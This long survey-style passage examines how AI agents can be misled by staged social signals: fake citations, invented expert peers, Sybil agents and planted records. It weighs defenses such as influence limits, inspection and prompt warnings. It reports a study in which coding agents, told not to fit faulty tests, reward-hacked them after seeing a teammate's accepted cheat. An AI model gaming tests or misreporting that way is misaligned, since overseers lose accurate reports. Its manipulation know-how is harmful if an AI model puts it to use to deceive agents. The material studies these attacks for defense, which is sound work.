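Some experiments have tested whether references influence a model judge, a language model that grades answers. Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references to one answer in a pair. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) summarizes their finding as an authority bias, in which judges took references, even irrelevant ones, as a sign of quality. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests for the same bias by having a model invent a book, with an author and page number, as the source of a sentence.

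The bias doesn't appear in every test. *Style Outweighs Substance* added genuine references to answers, first as a list at the end and then spread through the text in a formal style. Neither version raised the scores from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which often called the references unnecessary and marked the answer down for them.

The design of these tests limits what they can show. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a model add fabricated citations and academic jargon to wrong answers and rewrite correct answers in a casual or hesitant style. A judge that picks the wrong answer may be responding to the citations, the jargon, or the correct answer's style. *Belief in Authority* (2026) criticizes experiments for inserting artificial cues that bear little resemblance to how authority comes up in practice.

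A fake reference comes from the writer of the answer, whereas a citation count appears to come from other scientists. Evidence that a judge trusts fake references is therefore only weak evidence that it would trust citation counts.

### From a bought citation to a misled research agent

A research agent searches the literature, decides which papers to rely on, and reports an answer. Someone with a financial interest in that answer, such as a company whose product has one favorable study, might want to raise that study's citation count. The table lists what would have to happen for this to change the agent's answer.

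| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Someone can buy or fabricate citations | Tested: Ibrahim and colleagues did both |
| The fakes enter the public count | Tested on Google Scholar; Scopus leaves out many suspicious ones |
| The agent, or its search tool, uses that count | Varies with the tool; no measurements |
| A higher count makes the agent more likely to pick the paper | Not tested for papers; displayed counts do influence choices of songs and products |
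| Picking the paper changes the agent's answer | Not tested with bought citations; experiments on model judges give mixed results |

Filling the gaps by observation alone is risky because highly cited papers are often better or more relevant, and they also tend to appear higher in search results. An agent that relies on them may be responding to their content or rank rather than their citation counts. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment with search agents, found that comparing documents at different ranks without controlling for other differences exaggerated the effect of rank. The same problem would affect any study that compared papers with high and low citation counts without changing the counts.

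A small change to Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment would test the crucial fourth step. Researchers could show the same 120 papers with randomly assigned citation counts and check whether the models tended to choose papers with higher counts. They could then repeat this with a search tool that ranks papers by citations but hides the counts, since the ClawHub case suggests that a fake signal can influence agents through a ranking even when the signal itself is hidden.

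If research agents respond to citations the way shopping agents respond to reviews, manipulators would gain most by promoting obscure papers. Buying 50 citations would take a paper from 5 to 55, an elevenfold increase, but would make almost no difference to a paper that already had 1,000.

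## Agents that copy other agents

AI agents see people's choices added up in download and citation counts. They also increasingly see one another's choices, because developers put them in teams that share answers, code and notes. *Peer conformity* means an agent changes its answer or behavior after seeing other agents' answers or behavior.

Peer conformity differs from being persuaded by an argument. If a teammate points out a mistake in a calculation, the agent can check the calculation, and it doesn't matter who the teammate is or how many others agree. It also differs from following an anonymous count, such as the recommendation totals in Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, because teammates have names and roles, which a manipulator can invent along with the answers.

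Following a peer's reasoning isn't reliably safer than copying its bare answer. In five-agent debates, *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) identified 487 cases in which agents adopted a peer's answer because of the peer's reasoning. The switch corrected a mistake in 146 cases, introduced one in 166, and left the agent wrong in 175.

### Ten copies are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time, and all ten answer yes. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and the answer is almost certainly yes. But if the agents are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the other nine answers add no information, so the ratio is 2.33 and the chance that the answer is yes is still 70 percent.

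Real copies fall between these extremes. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth about this many independent agents:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents that ran on the same model, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated prediction market with ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent alone.

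Mixing models from different companies may not help much. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

Some of this agreement may come from how much the questions vary in difficulty. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that two models can agree more often than chance predicts just because both do better on easy questions than on hard ones. For example, suppose half the questions are hard, and each model is right 95 percent of the time on easy questions and 45 percent on hard ones. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong 70.5 percent of the time. Someone who knew only their overall accuracy of 70 percent would expect 58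 percent.

A staged signal that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool the others. An agent that takes their agreement as confirmation then becomes more confident in the mistake. Sybil agents are the extreme case, because one party runs them all under different names and designs their answers to agree.

### What makes an agent give way

In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave a model, usually GPT-4o-mini, a multiple-choice question and then told it another agent's answer. The model changed its answer 48 percent of the time when the other agent had picked the model's second choice, and 29 percent when the other agent had picked the option the model ranked least likely. It switched most often when its initial confidence was low.

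When there were several peers, the model's answer depended on how the prompt presented them. If the prompt gave totals, the model mostly chose the majority's answer. If it listed peers one by one, the model usually kept its own answer once three or more of them agreed with it. The model switched more often when the prompt listed the disagreeing peers first.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 open models on pictures. In the main task, a model chose which of two colored squares matched a third, and the researchers used only pictures it always got right on its own. The prompt then reported that other participants had chosen the wrong square. With up to ten such reports, some models chose the wrong square almost every time. For other models, the error rate leveled off after three or four reports, as it does for people, although people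 in such experiments typically err only 30 to 40 percent of the time.

Dissent reduced conformity. In one Qwen model, conformity fell markedly when 20 percent of the reported answers were correct and almost disappeared when half were. People respond similarly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) notes that in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a single ally cut conformity from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent.

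Bellina and colleagues also found that models conformed more on harder pictures, but models that were more confident in the right answer did not consistently conform less. This seems to conflict with the results of Cho and colleagues. One possible reason is that the models had already answered every picture correctly, so their confidence may have varied too little to matter.

The models conformed more when the prompt described the other participants as scientists or judges, and less when it described them as chatbots. Assigning a model and the other participants to the same arbitrary group also increased conformity. A manipulator therefore has a reason to present fake agents as experts or teammates.

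Newer models seem harder to push into obvious errors. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, choose words to complete ten sentences. Each model completed every sentence 100 times alone and, for each of several group sizes, 100 times after seeing other participants' answers. When ten participants favored a word that the model sometimes used itself, the model chose that word more often by an average of 49 percentage points. When they favored a word with a very different meaning, the model's choices didn't change. A single participant caused a shift of 22 points, and ten had little more effect than five.

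Many of those shifts were harmless, since several words fit each sentence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents on an accounting task with more at stake. A peer who challenged the agent's estimate without evidence changed it at least some of the time in 11 of 12 model settings. But when a company's finance chief pushed for management's preferred figure, the GPT-6, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet agents never lowered their estimates. They discounted a challenger with an obvious interest in the result, but a manipulator can hide that interest by using a Sybil agent.

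### Are agents easier to mislead than to correct?

Conformity would be less of a problem if right answers spread as easily as wrong ones. An agent's *receptivity* is its readiness to change its mind when others are right. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) used 2,500 questions to compare how readily four small open models switch to right and wrong answers. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and then answered again.

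In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers and corrected 32.7 percent of their wrong ones. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 percent of their correct answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5 percent of their wrong answers. Unanimous peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47 percentage points and the rate of helpful ones by only 19.

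The comparison condition exaggerates this contrast because it already favored the right answer, which had three votes when no other answer had more than one. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B adopted their right answer 98 percent of the time and gave up its own right answer 96 percent of the time, so it was about as easy to correct as to mislead. The other three models were still easier to mislead than to correct. Qu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder and the peers gave no reasons.

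The 62.9 percent figure matters more to a manipulator than the contrast does. Lowering that figure has a drawback, because according to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), methods that make models resist wrong peers also tend to make them less receptive to right ones.

### Groups that stay tipped

In a group, each agent that conforms adds to the pressure on the next to do the same. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents running on the same model. Each agent held one of two opinions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". At every step, one agent saw a list of the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support, with no memory of its earlier choices.

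Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula described most of the choices well:

P(choose the first opinion) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]}

Here β is the strength of conformity, *h* is the model's own bias toward the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. If β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent that sees the other agents evenly split chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If all the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first less than 3 percent of the time.

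A group can therefore get stuck on an opinion that it wouldn't have reached from an even start. At β = 2, this can happen whenever the leaning is weaker than about 0.27, but at β = 1.2 the limit is only 0.05. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs were in this range for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for a Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 Mini.

The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. On one question about gender, 35 of them changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

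De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it gets stuck on the opposite of its usual choice, even when the choice is between cats and dogs. The agents had only their own leaning and the list to go on, and the models that could reason before answering did little or no reasoning. The results for 50 agents may not hold for groups of other sizes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size changed the outcome of a simple coordination game in irregular ways that depended on the model.

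### One accepted cheat

Agents copy behavior as well as opinions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code to fit the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

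Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing that the automated check had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Nobody had planted these cheats. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, apparently because they had been told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

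Vaid then planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated.

Agents may have copied accepted cheats both because acceptance suggested that the team tolerates cheating and because the cheats showed how to pass a test that honest code always fails. The "accepted" label clearly mattered, since adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. Many agents still copied, which suggests that the method mattered too. To the extent that agents copied for the method, they might ignore a planted cheat if honest work could also succeed.

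The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On one programming problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds.

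This is weaker evidence about the planted cheater than it first appears. An initial rate of 11 percent is about 21 of the 191 unplanted agents in a network, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so most of the early cheating must have had another cause. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest neighbors fail. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On the second programming problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 sessions, despite the planted cheaters. If the comparison between 44 and 2 percent pools both problems, part of the gap comes from the difference between the problems, not from the neighbors.

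Copying also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model that resists copying in one setting may not in another.

### Do agents conform because they recognize the experiment?

Many of these prompts resemble famous psychology experiments, which appear in language models' training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations of social behavior against six requirements: varied agents, real interaction, memory, no steering by the prompt, no awareness of the hypothesis, and comparison with data on real people. About 91 percent failed at least one. Only 16 percent of the studies of conformity and peer influence hid their purpose from most of the models asked to guess it.

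Some experiments come close to instructing agents to conform. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) prompts dissenting agents to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so an agent that goes along with the group may just be following instructions.

The auditors also reran the experiment by Cho and colleagues. This time the tested agent joined a round-table discussion and had to work out what the other agents thought, rather than reading a summary of their answers. Conformity fell, and in some configurations it vanished, but on average most of the effect survived. The overall odds ratio was 1.54, so if half of the agents switched in the original design, about 39 percent would switch in the new one. The new design changed several things at once, so the drop doesn't prove that agents had been conforming because they recognized the experiment.

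The table applies two of the audit's requirements to the studies in this section. The last column is a judgment based on how the tasks look.

| Study | Do agents interact? | Could a model guess that the study is about conformity? |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Mostly invented peers | Yes, according to the audit |
| Bellina and colleagues | Invented peers | Very likely, since one task copies Asch's |
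| Qu and colleagues | Invented peers | Likely |
| Rajasekaran and Vasileiou | Invented peers | Likely |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Yes, but only through lists of opinions | Likely |
| Vaid | Yes in teams and networks, planted records elsewhere | Less likely, though it might suspect a test of honesty |

The criticism applies least to Vaid's study, because its agents had a job to do and copying was incidental to it. The accounting task also looks like ordinary work, although its challenges were scripted. De Marzo and colleagues at least used a neutral prompt, asking the agent only which opinion it wants to support.

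The objection also applies less to manipulation, because the audit is about whether simulations reveal anything about human society, and a manipulator doesn't need agents to resemble people. Software that coordinates a team may paste five agents' answers into a sixth agent's prompt, which is much like the artificial setup that the auditors criticize, so the invented peers are realistic enough in that case. The remaining concern is that a model might conform only because it recognizes Asch's experiment, in which case it would conform less in real work.

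### How many Sybil agents does it take?

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. Agents met in random pairs and each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Once everyone used the same letter, the researchers introduced committed agents, which always used the other one.

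The share of committed agents needed to make the whole group switch letters ranged from 2 percent, or about one agent in a group of 48, to 67 percent. It depended on the model and on which letter the group was using, because groups tended to favor one letter even when individual agents had no initial preference. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favored letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 percent.

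The only goal in this game is to match others, and neither letter is correct. So these thresholds are probably a better guide to conventions, such as which file format a team uses, than to questions of fact.

Suppose 50 honest agents hold an opinion that their model leans toward with a strength of 0.1. Under the formula from De Marzo and colleagues, about 9 stubborn agents can tip the group if β, the strength of conformity, is 1.5, about 14 if it is 2, and about 22 if it is 3. In all three cases, the group keeps the new opinion after the stubborn agents leave. Strong conformity makes a group harder to tip, but it also lets the manipulator stop paying for the Sybil agents once they have succeeded.

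The influence of Sybil agents depends on their share of the messages an agent sees, not their share of the population. If 100 honest agents each post once and ten Sybil agents each post ten times, the Sybil agents produce half of all the messages.

Sybil agents may still fail if a few honest answers remain visible, given how strongly dissent reduced conformity in the picture tests. Complete agreement is hard to fake when a system picks an agent's peers at random. If half of a large population are Sybil agents, a random panel of six will consist entirely of them only 1.6 percent of the time, rising to 53 percent if they make up 90 percent of the population. A manipulator who can choose which peers the agent sees needs only six Sybil agents to fill the same panel.

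## Defenses in the agent's own design

Even a manipulator who supplies all of an agent's peers can't control how much weight the agent gives them. Designers can make the agent rely less on others' behavior, recognize more fakes, respond less predictably, or be less profitable to fool, but these changes usually also make it learn less from honest behavior.

### Discounting and capping

One rule is to discount every observation for the estimated fake share ε, but this alone does little when there are many observations. Suppose a package has 1,000 downloads, each by someone who is right 70 percent of the time, so each download has a likelihood ratio of 2.33. If the downloads are independent, the combined ratio is 2.33¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶⁸. Discounting for a fake share of 30 percent lowers the ratio for one download to 1.55, but 1,000 downloads still give a combined ratio of about 10¹⁹⁰.

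Counting independent sources helps much more. Suppose the 1,000 downloads come from seven companies, one of which made 940 of them because its servers fetch the package every hour. If each company counts once, the combined ratio is 1.55⁷, or about 21. The companies may also have followed the same recommendation, which would correlate their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the seven companies count as about 1.75 independent ones under the formula for groups of similar agents.

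| How the agent treats the 1,000 downloads | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the package is good |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and honest | about 10³⁶⁸ | practically 100% |
| Independent, 30 percent fake | about 10¹⁹⁰ | practically 100% |
| Seven sources, 30 percent fake | 21 | 96% |
| Seven correlated sources, 30 percent fake | 2.15 | 68% |

At that correlation, any number of sources counts as at most two independent ones, so the agent's confidence can't exceed 71 percent. Another 10,000 downloads from the same seven companies don't change that confidence, and each new fake company raises it by less than the one before, so staging more downloads soon costs more than it earns.

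The drawback is that a package with 100,000 independent users looks hardly better to the agent than one with seven. The rule also fails if the agent can't recognize which sources belong together. If it mistakes 30 fake companies for independent ones, the combined ratio is about 500,000 even after the discount. Manipulators can produce apparent sources in bulk, as the 301,000 accounts behind suspected fake-star campaigns on GitHub suggest.

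An agent's vulnerability to manipulation also depends on how it combines ratings. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that nearest-neighbor recommenders, which suggest whatever users with similar tastes liked, are highly susceptible. A fake account can copy a real user's ratings to become that user's closest neighbor, then give the manipulator's product a high rating so that the recommender suggests it. The paper also introduces more robust alternatives.

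### Letting sources earn influence

A fixed cap treats a source with years of good ratings the same as a new one. The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami introduced in 2007 and summarize in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, instead requires sources to earn their influence.

The system predicts how likely a user is to enjoy an item and updates the prediction as other people rate it. Each rater has a balance, and the limiter reduces the effect of each new rating so that a misleading one can't add more error than the balance covers. Once the user has rated the item, the system adds to the balance if the rater's rating improved the prediction and subtracts from it if the rating made the prediction worse. Every rater starts with *c*/*n*, where *c* is the total damage the designer will tolerate and *n* is the number of fake identities the system should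 withstand.

Suppose *c* is 1 and *n* is 1,000, and the system measures error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the user likes the item, 0 if not). A new rater starts with a balance of 0.001, which is enough to move a prediction of 50 percent by about 0.1 percentage points. If the rating is right, the balance nearly doubles. After 11 correct ratings of items predicted at 50 percent, the rater can move a prediction from 50 to 100 percent.

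A group of 1,000 fake raters can't cause more than 1 unit of net damage in total, whatever they do. Raising the predicted chance that a user will like an item from 50 to 100 percent does 0.75 units of damage if the user dislikes it, so the limit allows little more than one such mistake. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many raters are honest. A rater who wants the most influence also does best by rating honestly.

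With this defense, the system also mostly ignores honest newcomers. In the example, withstanding a million fakes instead of a thousand raises the number of correct ratings needed from 11 to 21. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*.

The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. A rating can also distort later predictions, and an attacker who knows the recommender's algorithm can plan to exploit this, as Resnick and Sami acknowledge. The limiter also gets no feedback on items that the user never rates. And it counts all errors equally, so a manipulator could build up influence by rating phone cases accurately, then use it to promote a bad laptop. Measuring errors in dollars would fix this last problem.

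*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a protocol for a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. Under this protocol, the worst-case loss per user grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users.

### Judging before looking

An agent can also judge its options without seeing how popular they are, and then let popularity change that judgment by a limited amount. Suppose a shopping program scores kettles out of 10 from their specifications, and sales figures can add at most half a point. A kettle that scored 7.6 can then beat one that scored 8, but a kettle that scored 5 can't, whatever its sales. Fake sales can therefore never make the program buy a kettle that it scored more than half a point below the best one. The program can still use real sales figures to choose between kettles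 with close scores.

Models seem to need this protection when choices are close. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choices among papers, products and job candidates where the best option was only slightly better than the rest. A weaker option was then given a misleading cue, such as a claim of 12,000 GitHub stars or more than 10,000 sales in a month. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models often chose the weaker option, although they could identify the best one. A half-point limit would keep such mistakes small but wouldn't prevent them.

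Hiding the counts also removes the influence of early leads. Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the agents that saw no recommendation counts into two halves, and each song's share of recommendations was nearly the same in both. The verdicts were consistent but not necessarily correct, since all the agents ran on the same model. Neither study tested the second step, which is to let popularity have a limited influence again. Ordinary code should probably apply the limit, because a model that sees the sales figures might revise its scores to match them.

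This defense requires scoring every candidate, which takes time, and it helps little when the agent has almost no information to judge by. If 500 new meme coins all look alike, their scores will be within half a point of one another and popularity will decide. The defense also fails if popularity has already determined which options the agent sees, as in ClawHub's search results.

### Checking the object itself

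An agent that tests the code, reads the paper or measures the product has less need to know what others chose. To fool it, someone must fake the code, paper or product itself, which is usually harder than faking a download count. For example, an agent might have noticed that Silverfort's test skill secretly sent out users' names if it had first read the code or run it in isolation.

Models sometimes fail to make even simple checks. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools in which only one tool could do the job. In one case, the user wanted to email 120 people, and the tools could reach 3 and 500 recipients. When neither description contained praise, GPT-5.4 Nano chose the tool with too low a numerical limit 16 percent of the time. When that tool's description contained four kinds of praise, including a claim of popularity, it did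 so 51 percent of the time. Praise never led either model to pick a tool that didn't cover the right region or language.

The mistakes were most common when the comparison took an extra step. For a 300-megabyte file, Nano usually chose the praised tool with a 5-megabyte limit over one with a 2-gigabyte limit. When the descriptions listed the limits in separate fields and left out the praise, Nano chose correctly in 88 percent of all the tasks with numerical limits, up from 49 percent. An agent could extract such fields itself and compare them with ordinary code, although Wang tested only descriptions that already contained them.

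Inspection takes time and computing power, and reading unfamiliar material exposes an agent to prompt injection. A clean result may also no longer hold once the object changes. The owner of the GitHub project added a malware link six months later, so an agent that checked the project at first would have found nothing wrong. Inspection also helps little when an object's value depends on a future event, since examining a Polymarket share can't show whether there will be a military strike tonight.

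### Costly signals and fresh records

When inspection isn't possible, an agent can cut the manipulator's profit by giving more weight to signals that are expensive to fake. It should give a signal less weight when someone could gain more by misleading it, because this defense fails once the gain exceeds the cost of faking the signal.

Trading records need a further precaution, because anyone with 1,024 wallets can produce one that has won ten even-money bets in a row. An agent can guard against this by using past results only to shortlist wallets, then judging each wallet by the bets it makes afterward. If the agent shortlists 20 wallets that were just lucky, the chance that any of them wins its next ten even-money bets is about 2 percent. A manipulator would need about a million wallets to guarantee that one wins 20 even-money bets in a row.

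Checking records helped copiers in Luo and colleagues' tests on past trades, but a copier that waits for ten more bets misses any profit from copying them. Checking records also does not protect against a skilled trader who earns an excellent record honestly and then uses it to sell worthless coins to followers.

### Training against manipulators

Designers can also expose an agent to manipulation before someone else does. Wang, Wellman, Christopher Hoang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik gave the traders that read the order book in their simulated market two ways to adapt to spoofing. *Learning-Based Trading Strategies in the Face of Market Manipulation* also presents this idea.

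The first defense was to ignore orders at one price level. Without a spoofer, traders lost the most by ignoring the best bid and ask, and lost little by ignoring the second or third level. Fake orders distorted prices most when the spoofer placed them just behind the best bid. Traders could therefore ignore the level where fake orders did the most harm and still use the most informative orders. Those who ignored that level earned more, and the price distortion nearly disappeared. When all the ordinary traders could choose their own strategies, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their combined gains.

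The second method was to bid slightly more, or ask slightly less, than the order book suggested. This increased traders' earnings with or without a spoofer, apparently because it helped them complete more trades. Spoofing still hurt them, however. Combining the two methods gave them most of the benefits of both.

A spoofer could respond by moving its orders to a level that the traders still read. Wang and Wellman found that spoofing was less profitable with orders farther from the best bid, but they tested this on traders who read the whole order book. In their final comparisons, only the traders could change strategies.

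*Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2020) describes a market maker trained against an opponent that also learns. The market maker is a program that earns the spread by offering both to buy and to sell, and the opponent gained whatever the market maker lost. At each of 200 steps, the opponent could set how fast the price drifted up or down, how often customers arrived, and how sensitive customers were to the market maker's prices. The table shows how market makers performed after training in an ordinary market without an opponent.

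| Training | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
| Market with randomly chosen conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Opponent controls customer arrivals | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Opponent controls customers' price sensitivity | 66.9 | 12.7 |
| Opponent controls price drift | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Opponent controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary market, small penalty for holding shares | 66.1 | 7.4 |

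The opponent that controlled price drift learned to push the price down when the market maker held shares and up when it owed them. The market maker learned to keep its holdings small. Training against the strongest opponent reduced its average profit by about 3 percent and made its results 44 percent less variable.

The agent learned nothing useful from training against opponents that controlled only the customers' behavior, so the defense depends on training against the right kind of attack. A simple penalty for holding shares worked nearly as well as training against the strongest opponent, though a designer has to choose the size of the penalty.

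*Robust Trading via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* presents this kind of training as protection against price manipulation. But Spooner and Savani's market maker saw only the time and its own holdings, so nobody could have misled it with a staged signal. It learned to lose less when prices moved against it, but not to recognize deception. An agent that reads the order book would need to train against an opponent that places fake orders, perhaps like the program that learned to spoof in Byrd's simulation.

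### Limited and randomized responses

An agent that can't tell whether a signal is staged can still make fooling it less profitable by copying with smaller trades. In the pool of 1,000 tokens from the copy-trading example, the leader made 25 percent when a copier bought 100 tokens. If the copier buys 10, the leader makes about 2 percent, and a fee of just over 1 percent on each trade would eliminate that profit. Smaller trades also earn the copier less when the leader is honest.

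Limiting how much each copier buys protects the copiers as a group only if there are few of them. Ten copiers who each buy 10 tokens move the price as much as one who buys 100, and the leader again makes 25 percent. An agent usually can't see how many others follow the same wallet, but it can set a maximum price and refuse to buy once others have pushed the coin above it.

Copying programs are harder to predict if they randomly choose which purchases to respond to. A manipulator who spends an expected $55 to earn $300 on a second exchange profits if the programs respond every time. If they respond to a random tenth of purchases, the manipulator earns $30 on average, for a net loss of $25. But the programs then also miss nine out of ten honest signals, and a manipulator with ten times the stake on the second exchange can still profit.

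A copier can also randomize when it sells. In the pool example, selling before the leader half the time would cut its average loss from 20 to 10 percent. This fails against a leader who sells immediately after the copier buys.

Language models are also predictably influenced by the order of a list. When two tools had identical descriptions, the models in Wang's main study chose the first one 72 percentage points more often than the second. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the second. An agent can ask the model twice, reversing the order the second time, then accept the answer if both choices match and pick at random if they don't. This doubles the number of queries for each choice, but sellers no longer benefit from a better position in the list.

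Sometimes an agent is safest not trading. *Robust Market Making* (2025) builds on Spooner and Savani's approach with market makers that can decline to quote a price. A similar option, triggered by repeated losses on one stock, would have limited what the two Norwegian traders could take from Timber Hill's program. But a rival could deliberately trigger the shutdown to drive the program out of the market.

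### What prompts can and can't do

The easiest defense to add to a language model is a warning in its instructions. In an exploratory experiment, Wang told five models that some of the available tools came from commercial partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the heavily advertised tool 12 percentage points less often, but the other four models hardly changed. A "Sponsored" label on the advertised tool worked better, lowering its share of selections by 26 to 34 points for four of the five models. Unlike the warning, the label identified which tool to be wary of.

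The same difference between caution and information may explain the results in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. Hussain and Nielbo gave 23 open models questions from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (difficult science) and SimpleQA (recall of facts). Each model first answered every question alone.

The researchers showed each model the answers of four peers. When the model had first answered a question correctly, the peers all gave the same wrong answer, and *resistance* is the share of these questions on which the model kept its answer. When it had answered incorrectly, the peers all gave the right answer, and *receptivity* is the share on which the model switched to it. Without any defense, average resistance was 75 percent on MMLU, 41 percent on GPQA and 18 percent on SimpleQA, while receptivity was 60, 70 and 94 percent,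 respectively. The models followed their peers more often, whether the peers were right or wrong, when they were less able to verify the answers themselves.

The table shows how six defenses changed the MMLU results, in percentage points.

| Defense | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection (reconsider the answer) | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Question Distillation (condense the discussion) | +5.1 | −5.8 |
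| Anchored Reconsideration (change only for a reason the model can name) | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Empowered Persona (act as an independent thinker) | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Devil's Advocate (one peer gives a different wrong answer) | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Reasoning first (work through the question before answering) | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five defenses require an immediate answer. When Hussain and Nielbo plotted average resistance against average receptivity, these five and the undefended models fell close to a single downward-sloping line, which they call the frontier. R² was between 0.80 and 0.90 on all three sets of questions. A line through six averages could be misleading, but the slope was also negative for 22 of the 23 models individually on MMLU, and for all 23 on the other two sets. Each of the five prompts made models less likely to change their answers without making them better at telling right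 peers from wrong ones.

Whether reflection improves accuracy overall depends on how often the peers are wrong. Suppose a model working alone answers 75 percent of MMLU questions correctly and its peers always agree with one another. Reflection then raises its accuracy by about 5.9 points when the peers are wrong and lowers it by about 3.8 points when they are right, so it helps overall only if they are wrong more than 39 percent of the time. On GPQA, where the models answered 37 percent of questions correctly, the peers would have to be wrong more than 77 percent of the time. A prompt that protects an agent surrounded by Sybil agents can therefore make it less accurate in an honest team.

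Reasoning first was the only defense that improved both resistance and receptivity, and it did so only on some questions. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It had no clear effect on subjects that depend on memory. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other defenses did. Reasoning helps if it gives the model evidence that didn't come from its peers, but the models rarely worked out the correct answers on GPQA.

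Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after noticing the pattern, which makes a chance result more likely, but someone who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 the same way. They recommend having agents work out an answer before seeing their peers' answers, although in their own tests the peers' answers were already in the prompt. They also expect looking up a fact or running a tool to help on questions where reasoning doesn't, but they haven't tested this.

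How the peers stated their answers also mattered. On MMLU, models abandoned 22.8 percent of their correct answers when peers simply stated a wrong one, 24.9 percent when peers added a one-line reason, and only 18.6 percent when peers claimed to be certain.

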